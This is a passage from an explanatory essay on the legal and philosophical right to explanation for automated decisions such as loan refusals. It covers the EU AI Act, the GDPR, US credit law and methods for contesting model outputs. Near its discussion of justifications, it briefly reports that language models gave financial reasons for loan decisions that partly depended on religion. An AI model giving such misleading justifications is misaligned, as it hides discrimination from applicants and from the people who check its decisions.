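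It is less clear what an explanation under Article 86 must contain. An employer might say that the software ranked the candidates, that a recruiter read the top 20 applications, and that experience and qualifications were the main criteria. This describes the system's role and arguably the "main elements" of the decision, but it doesn't tell a candidate why they came 21st. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the information must let people effectively challenge a decision. The Court of Justice drew the same requirement from the GDPR's right to contest a decision. Article 86 contains no right to contest, so a court would have to find another basis for the requirement.

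### When Article 86 starts to apply

The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave for Article 86. But in July 2026 the EU amended the act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the amendment postpones three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

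Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment doesn't mention it. The consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows its wording unchanged. Read literally, the article has applied since 2 August 2026.

That reading gives people very little, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the provision that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no Annex III use legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

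The other reason is that Article 111 exempts older systems. When a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules begin, the act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Any scoring system a lender uses today will have been on the market before those rules begin in December 2027. So even if Article 86 is already in force, it seems to bind nobody yet, and from December 2027 it will bind mainly those who use new or redesigned systems.

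The exemption may last a long time because, according to the amendment's preamble, it covers every unit of a type and model if at least one unit was lawfully on the market in time. A lender could start using an old design in 2029 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A court might disagree with this reading. According to the preamble, the grace period exists to give "providers", the companies that supply the systems, enough time, whereas Article 86 imposes a duty on the organisations that use them. But Article 111 refers to "operators", which includes both, and the wording of an article counts for more than the preamble. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commission says that the obligations for the systems in Annex III begin on 2 December 2027, with no exception for Article 86.

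The official reasons for the delay don't apply very well to explanations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards meant to help companies comply, and had published only one standard for high-risk systems by then. A company may well need such standards to test a system or document its data, but it hardly needs them to tell a job applicant what part the software played in the decision.

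Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the demands without fixing them.

One part of the amendment makes it easier for lenders to check their decisions for bias, though they don't have to do so. The check requires sensitive data, such as applicants' race or religion. The amended act lets makers and users of AI systems process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including artificial data, won't do. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards.

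### The plan to rewrite the GDPR

A second omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the GDPR itself. It is part of a package that is supposed to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Two of the omnibus's proposals affect the right to explanation.

The first would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of cases where companies may make solely automated decisions. The list would match the current exceptions, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

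Supporters can fairly say that the current rule is unclear. A human could in principle decide almost any loan application, so a strict reading of "necessary" would rule out automated lending without consent. Opponents can object that "necessary" would lose most of its force. A company in Uber's position could argue that managing contracts with thousands of drivers requires automatic suspensions, even if an employee could have reviewed each case. The rights to human intervention and to contest a decision would remain, and the court's reasoning in CK's case rests on those rights. The right to explanation would probably survive, but the ban on automated decisions would be weaker.

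The other proposal would let companies refuse a request for access, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies complain that people use requests to gain an advantage in unrelated disputes. But someone who was refused a loan may want an explanation in order to start a dispute. In a 2023 case about a patient who wanted to sue a dentist, the Court of Justice held that people don't have to justify a request for their records, even if their purpose has nothing to do with data protection.

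Under the new wording, a lender could hardly call it abuse to ask for an explanation in order to contest an automated refusal, because the court has said the information is meant for that purpose. Someone seeking evidence for a discrimination lawsuit would be less protected. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because the company tends to hold the most important evidence of discrimination. Lawmakers could remove it by stating that a request made to pursue a legal claim is never abuse.

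None of this is law yet. Member state governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and will now negotiate with the European Parliament. Articles 15 and 22 stay as they are until the two sides agree.

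The public argument has mostly been about other parts of the package, especially the use of personal data to train AI. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) quotes the Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the talks, as saying the position would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy". The privacy organisation noyb, in *AI* (2026), sees "massive loopholes for AI". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise says the position protects trade secrets and weakens data protection.

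Business groups have the opposite complaint. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv complains that the governments are backing away from simplifying the GDPR.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows solely automated decisions, defined as those with no "meaningful human involvement", and keeps strict limits only for those that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. A company must still give people information about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The act has no rule on how detailed that information must be. British courts may consider the two rulings on credit scores but don't have to follow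 them.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. They must send the specific principal reasons, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Lenders can't simply say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. The rule applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so there has been no American equivalent of Europe's long argument about the word "solely".

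However, the reasons can be very short. According to the official commentary on the rules, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant with an income of $25,000 and debts of $12,000 might receive a letter that lists income and debt, but not how much either would have to change. The explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for CK would include those amounts. But the American applicant gets the letter within about 30 days, without having to sue.

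In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law that extended the duty to give reasons to cover AI-assisted decisions about jobs, housing and other important matters. Organisations would have had to explain how, and how much, the AI system contributed to an unfavourable decision, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. After businesses objected, the state postponed these duties, then rewrote the law in 2026 before they had taken effect.

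## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A lender refuses a loan because its model puts the applicant's risk of default at 8 percent, above the lender's limit of 3 percent. The estimate is high mainly because the lender's records show three missed payments in the past year. What the applicant needs to know next depends on whether those records are right.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its records show late payments. If the records are right, the applicant may want to know how to get a different answer next time. Paying every bill on time for a year might be enough. This is called recourse, and it leaves the original refusal in place. If the applicant never missed a payment, this advice is useless. That applicant needs contestability, which means a way to get the lender to correct the record and reverse the refusal.

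Researchers have paid far more attention to recourse than to contesting decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that this is partly because lenders have little reason to provide evidence against themselves. Recourse also requires different information. It concerns things people can change, such as their debts, while a discrimination complaint usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, conclude that one counterfactual explanation can't be expected to serve both purposes.

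### The moral case for a right to explanation

Courts have now decided that European law contains a right to explanation, but not whether people everywhere ought to have one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that they should. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules they live under, to plan around those rules, and to get mistakes corrected.
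2. This interest is especially weighty in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can stand up for themselves within them.
3. Opaque algorithms threaten this ability, as opaque bureaucracies always have.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
5. The cost of providing explanations is low enough that nobody could reasonably reject the duty.
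6. People therefore have a right to explanation.

In support of the fourth premise, Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, was able to file a discrimination complaint with some evidence but no explanation. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would need the employer to say why it considered the test relevant to the job, because they don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't have seen what the score meant.

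That is a fair reply, but it supports free legal help at least as well as it supports explanations. Vredenburgh wants both explanations and free experts to help people use them.

The lender would state the rules it applied and its reasons for them. People would also learn what generally helps borrowers satisfy those rules, and Vredenburgh wants this part of the explanation to cover what causes people to repay, not what changes the model's output.

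One objection to the fifth premise is that a short, general explanation is cheap to produce but may be useless to the person who gets it, while one written for that person may cost too much. Vredenburgh answers that explaining the general rules is often enough, citing an Australian program for detecting welfare fraud. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they rightly claimed benefits for having no income. Anyone with seasonal work could see the mistake once they knew the method.

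But the Australian method was simple enough to state in a sentence. For a model with 1,414 trees, Vredenburgh suggests explaining a simpler model that behaves similarly. Rudin warned that this simpler model may be wrong about the person asking for an explanation.

### Philosophers who deny the right

Elanor Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people can have a right to them. It may be impossible to find out what made the difference to an opaque model's decision. Even if it is possible, the person affected may also need to know the reason that factor mattered. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. That history might matter because it shows responsible use of credit, or only because it tends to go with wealth, which would be less fair. Taylor thinks asking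 a machine for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. A right to explanation would also expose companies to much closer scrutiny than bank managers ever faced.

Defenders of the right have an answer to each point. Even if nobody understands the model, a program can search for a change that would reverse a refusal. The reasons can come from the lender, which chose to use borrowing history and can say why. Taylor agrees that institutions may have such reasons but notes that they often keep them secret, which a right to explanation could change. American lenders already have to give reasons for refusals, but very short ones satisfy the law, so this doesn't show that lenders could bear the burden of Vredenburgh's fuller explanations.

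Taylor would judge automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Like the remedies that Edwards and Veale preferred, this would do more to combat discrimination than to help one applicant whose record contains a false entry. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives.

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg also reject a general right to explanation. They consider it often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary from MINT, a research group they belong to. In earlier work with a different co-author, Grote argued that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to make real use of explanations, and that independent institutions should check models for safety. Huang and Grote now reply that all these alternatives leave out the individual's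 ability to act.

### What makes a refusal wrong

To contest a refusal, an applicant has to claim that it is wrong, which can mean different things. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches the fact the lender cares about, so that the lender approves exactly those who will repay. Since nobody knows this in advance, the lender has to rely on probabilities. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's features x:

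approve if P(repay | x) > τ

Here τ is the lender's cut-off, 97 percent in the example. The lender doesn't know the true probability either. Its actual decision uses the model's estimate p̂ and the recorded features x̃, which may contain mistakes:

approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Suppose 100 applicants each have a true default risk of 8 percent, and the lender refuses them all. Every refusal is epistemically correct, but about 92 are normatively wrong because those applicants would have repaid. An applicant who says "I would have paid you back" is probably right, but has no argument that the lender broke its own policy.

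Both definitions hold lenders to their own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues chose them because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles. But a lender could still make "correct" decisions with an absurdly strict cut-off, or with a model that uses race because race helps to predict default. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections to other research.

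### Why a strange explanation isn't proof

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. The tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more does not make someone a safer borrower, so this counterfactual seems to give the applicant strong grounds for a complaint.

If two such similar applications deserve the same decision, the tree was wrong about one of them, because it treated them differently. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. The applicant has proved only that there is an error somewhere near their own case, and most models make errors near most people.

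A small example shows how this happens. One number x describes each applicant and equals their true chance of repaying. The lender's cut-off is 0.5, and its model is

p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The first two cases below follow the paper's counterexamples, and the third is an addition:

| Applicant | Explanation | Conflict with common sense | Was this applicant's decision wrong? |
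|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2, refused | Counterfactual: approved at 0.26 | Such similar people should get the same decision | No, the approval at 0.26 is wrong |
| x = 0.6, approved | LIME: a slope of −2 | A higher x should help | No, and neither is any other decision within 0.1 |
| x = 0.9, refused | LIME: a slope of −2 | A higher x should help | Yes |

LIME, which fits a straight line to the model near one case, gives the same slope at 0.6 and at 0.9. A common-sense objection to the slope is correct in both cases, but only the applicant at 0.9 has a legitimate complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if LIME's line fits closely enough and slopes the wrong way, some of the model's probabilities nearby must be wrong. This is an even weaker result than showing that a nearby decision is wrong.

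They reach a similar result for anchors, which are rules that are enough to determine the model's decision. A smaller tree refused everyone who had a certain kind of checking account and wanted a loan of more than 31 months. Common sense might suggest that people with good savings should get such loans. If so, the tree was wrong about ten people in the training data who had good savings but met its conditions for refusal.

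Each of those ten could then say that their own refusal was wrong, which seems to go beyond saying that there is an error "somewhere". (The person in the paper's counterexample falls just outside the common-sense condition.) But the ten don't need the anchor to argue this, because anyone who knows for certain that their savings are sufficient for approval already knows that the lender should have approved them.

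### Three kinds of stronger evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose other evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models by the same procedure, changing only details such as the random seed, and 40 of them would approve the applicant. The estimated lower bound on the probability that the decision is wrong is then

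min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.40, 0.60) = 40%

If the applicant's features warrant approval, the 60 models that refuse are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, the 40 that approve are wrong. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant.

That helps the applicant less than it seems to, because the lender has already drawn its model and used it to refuse the application. If refusal was correct, the model is right, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of that. If 95 of the 100 models would approve the application, the refusal looks far more suspicious, but the bound falls to 5 percent. The applicant would do better to cite the 95 approvals than the theorem.

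The theorem also assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender's model is a random draw from the equally good ones. A real lender may have picked its model because it was more stable or treated groups more equally. It may also average all 100 models. Its model would then have to be compared with other averages, which would disagree much less, so averaging could remove the applicant's evidence without necessarily making the prediction about them more accurate. If all 100 models make the same mistake about the applicant, the bound is zero even though the prediction is wrong.

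Still, a 40–60 split shows that the refusal depended heavily on an arbitrary choice. The lender would struggle to explain why that choice should decide whether someone gets a loan.

An applicant whose data are wrong has a simpler case. If the applicant proves the error and the model approves the corrected application, the lender should reverse its decision. This argument assumes that the model is right, but a lender can hardly deny that while continuing to use it. For this, applicants need to see the data about them and test a limited number of corrected inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. The previous argument assumes correct data and a possibly faulty model, while this one assumes the reverse, so an applicant can't combine them at full strength.

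The last kind of evidence is a fact the model never considered. For example, the applicant may have missed the payments only because they were in hospital for those three months. Freiesleben and colleagues support considering such facts with a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the lender knows the true probabilities.

If every wrong decision counts equally, the theorem holds in general only for a cut-off of 50 percent. Take 1,000 people with a default risk of 2 percent. A lender with a cut-off of 3 percent approves them all and makes 20 mistakes. It then learns a fact that splits them into 500 people with no risk and 500 with a risk of 4 percent. It refuses the second group, of whom 480 would have repaid, so it now makes 480 mistakes. The lender still gains, because its cut-off makes sense only if one default costs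 about as much as losing 32 good customers. More evidence therefore serves the lender's goals, but it may not benefit applicants as a group.

An individual applicant can avoid this problem by mentioning only facts that help. The lender then has to judge how much a hospital stay matters, without a model to calculate it and without the facts the applicant left out. That judgment usually requires a person with the authority to negotiate.

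Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. Its right to express a point of view fits evidence of overlooked facts well, and people can already check the data held about them. The case for evidence from rival models is weaker, because providing it would oblige lenders to train models they never intended to use.

### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

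Huang and Grote set a lower standard for explanations. They consider a decision contestable if the applicant has enough information to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to reverse the decision. By that standard, the German applicant has a good case, because the lender would have to defend at least one of two inconsistent decisions.

Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. If an employer's model would have accepted a candidate had they been white, the candidate has grounds for a complaint, even if another change, such as an extra year of experience, would also have led to acceptance. But the candidate has to receive the right counterfactual. A model might still reject a candidate if only their race or only their sex were different, but accept them if both were. Five such yes-or-no characteristics give 31 combinations of changes to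 check.

An explanation can even help someone find the fact that the model didn't account for. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a patient, Yaojun, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, which can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He can use the counterfactual to work out which part of his medical history to bring up, though he needs some medical knowledge to do so.

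Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt for a mortgage applicant, she will notice only if the counterfactual happens to mention debt. Showing her the record is easier and more reliable. The bank may also choose the counterfactual that is least likely to cause it trouble.

Huang and Grote want applicants to put their own questions to the model, with help from case workers who know the law and the subject. They would limit the number of questions, because answers can reveal private data or let someone copy the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar what-if access. The two teams disagree about how much a counterfactual proves, but both would let applicants choose which counterfactuals to see.

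### Justification in place of explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that lenders should give applicants a justification instead of the output of technical methods. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how they lead to the verdict, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind it. A judge who relies on an expert also can't just write that the expert has decided, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard. The bank's justification should contain the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the refusal.

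Górski interprets the Consumer Credit Directive as including this requirement, because its right to explanation covers more than the "logic" of the automated processing. The proposal makes it much easier for an applicant to contest a decision. In Górski's earlier research, lawyers shown passages that software had highlighted as important didn't know how to interpret them.

A justification can be persuasive and have nothing to do with the decision. A bank could cite missed payments when its model had actually relied on the applicant's neighbourhood. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, supported by rules that capture expert knowledge, but language models have already given financial reasons for loan decisions that depended partly on religion. The Court of Justice asks for the principles "actually applied", so a justification invented afterwards would not be enough.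 Górski's proposal would be safer if the lender had to approve the loan whenever its stated reason turned out to be false, because the lender would then have a strong incentive to state the real one.

Technical methods don't satisfy the law on their own either. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared them with the requirements of data protection law, product safety and liability law, and the duties of company managers. It found that each field requires different properties and that current methods don't fully provide them, especially correctness and estimates of how far to trust an explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presented technical explanations to legal scholars and could not conclude that any one of the methods complied with the GDPR.

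Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. SHAP scored 4 for stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, while LIME, anchors and a popular counterfactual program each scored 1. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, revised from a chatbot's first draft, and the researchers warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. But an unstable explanation is a problem for someone contesting a decision, since a lender's stated reasons for refusing a loan could change before the appeal.

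### Testing a refusal letter

Suppose the applicant from the start of this section receives this letter:

> We have refused your loan application. Our model estimates your risk of default at 8 percent, and our limit is 3 percent. The main reason is that our records show three missed payments in the past year. Without them, the estimate would have been 2 percent and we would have approved the loan. You may ask a member of our staff to review this decision.

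It is better than many real letters, but it falls short of every standard in some way:

| Standard | What the applicant gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | A change that would have led to approval | How long missed payments count, and whether anything else would help |
| Lipton's two conditions | Claims that evidence could disprove | A commitment to change the decision if they are false |
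| The Court of Justice's ruling | One item of data and its effect on the result | The other data that the lender used |
| Informed self-advocacy | The lender's limit | The reasons for the limit, and what generally helps borrowers repay |
| Grounds for a review | Enough, if the payments never went missing | A way to test for discrimination |
| Grounds for a reversal | Enough, if the applicant can prove the record wrong | The results of rival models, and a chance to submit overlooked facts |
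| Justification | The main fact | The relevant contract terms or law, and an argument from the fact to the refusal |

The lender could fix much of this with one more paragraph:

> We enclose all the data we used about you, including the date of each missed payment and the company that reported it. We count missed payments because borrowers who have missed several are more likely to default. If an entry is wrong, or if we should know about something else, such as an illness, please tell us. We will correct any errors and run the model again, and a loan officer with the authority to approve your loan will consider anything the model leaves out. You can also test 20 changes to your application on our website.

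An applicant who never missed a payment could now get the refusal reversed, and one who had been in hospital could explain that to someone. An applicant who suspected discrimination could use the website to check whether a different address changes the result. The lender still hasn't mentioned any rival models. If it disclosed that 40 of 100 equally good models would have approved the loan, the applicant would then ask why it used one of the 60 that would have refused it.
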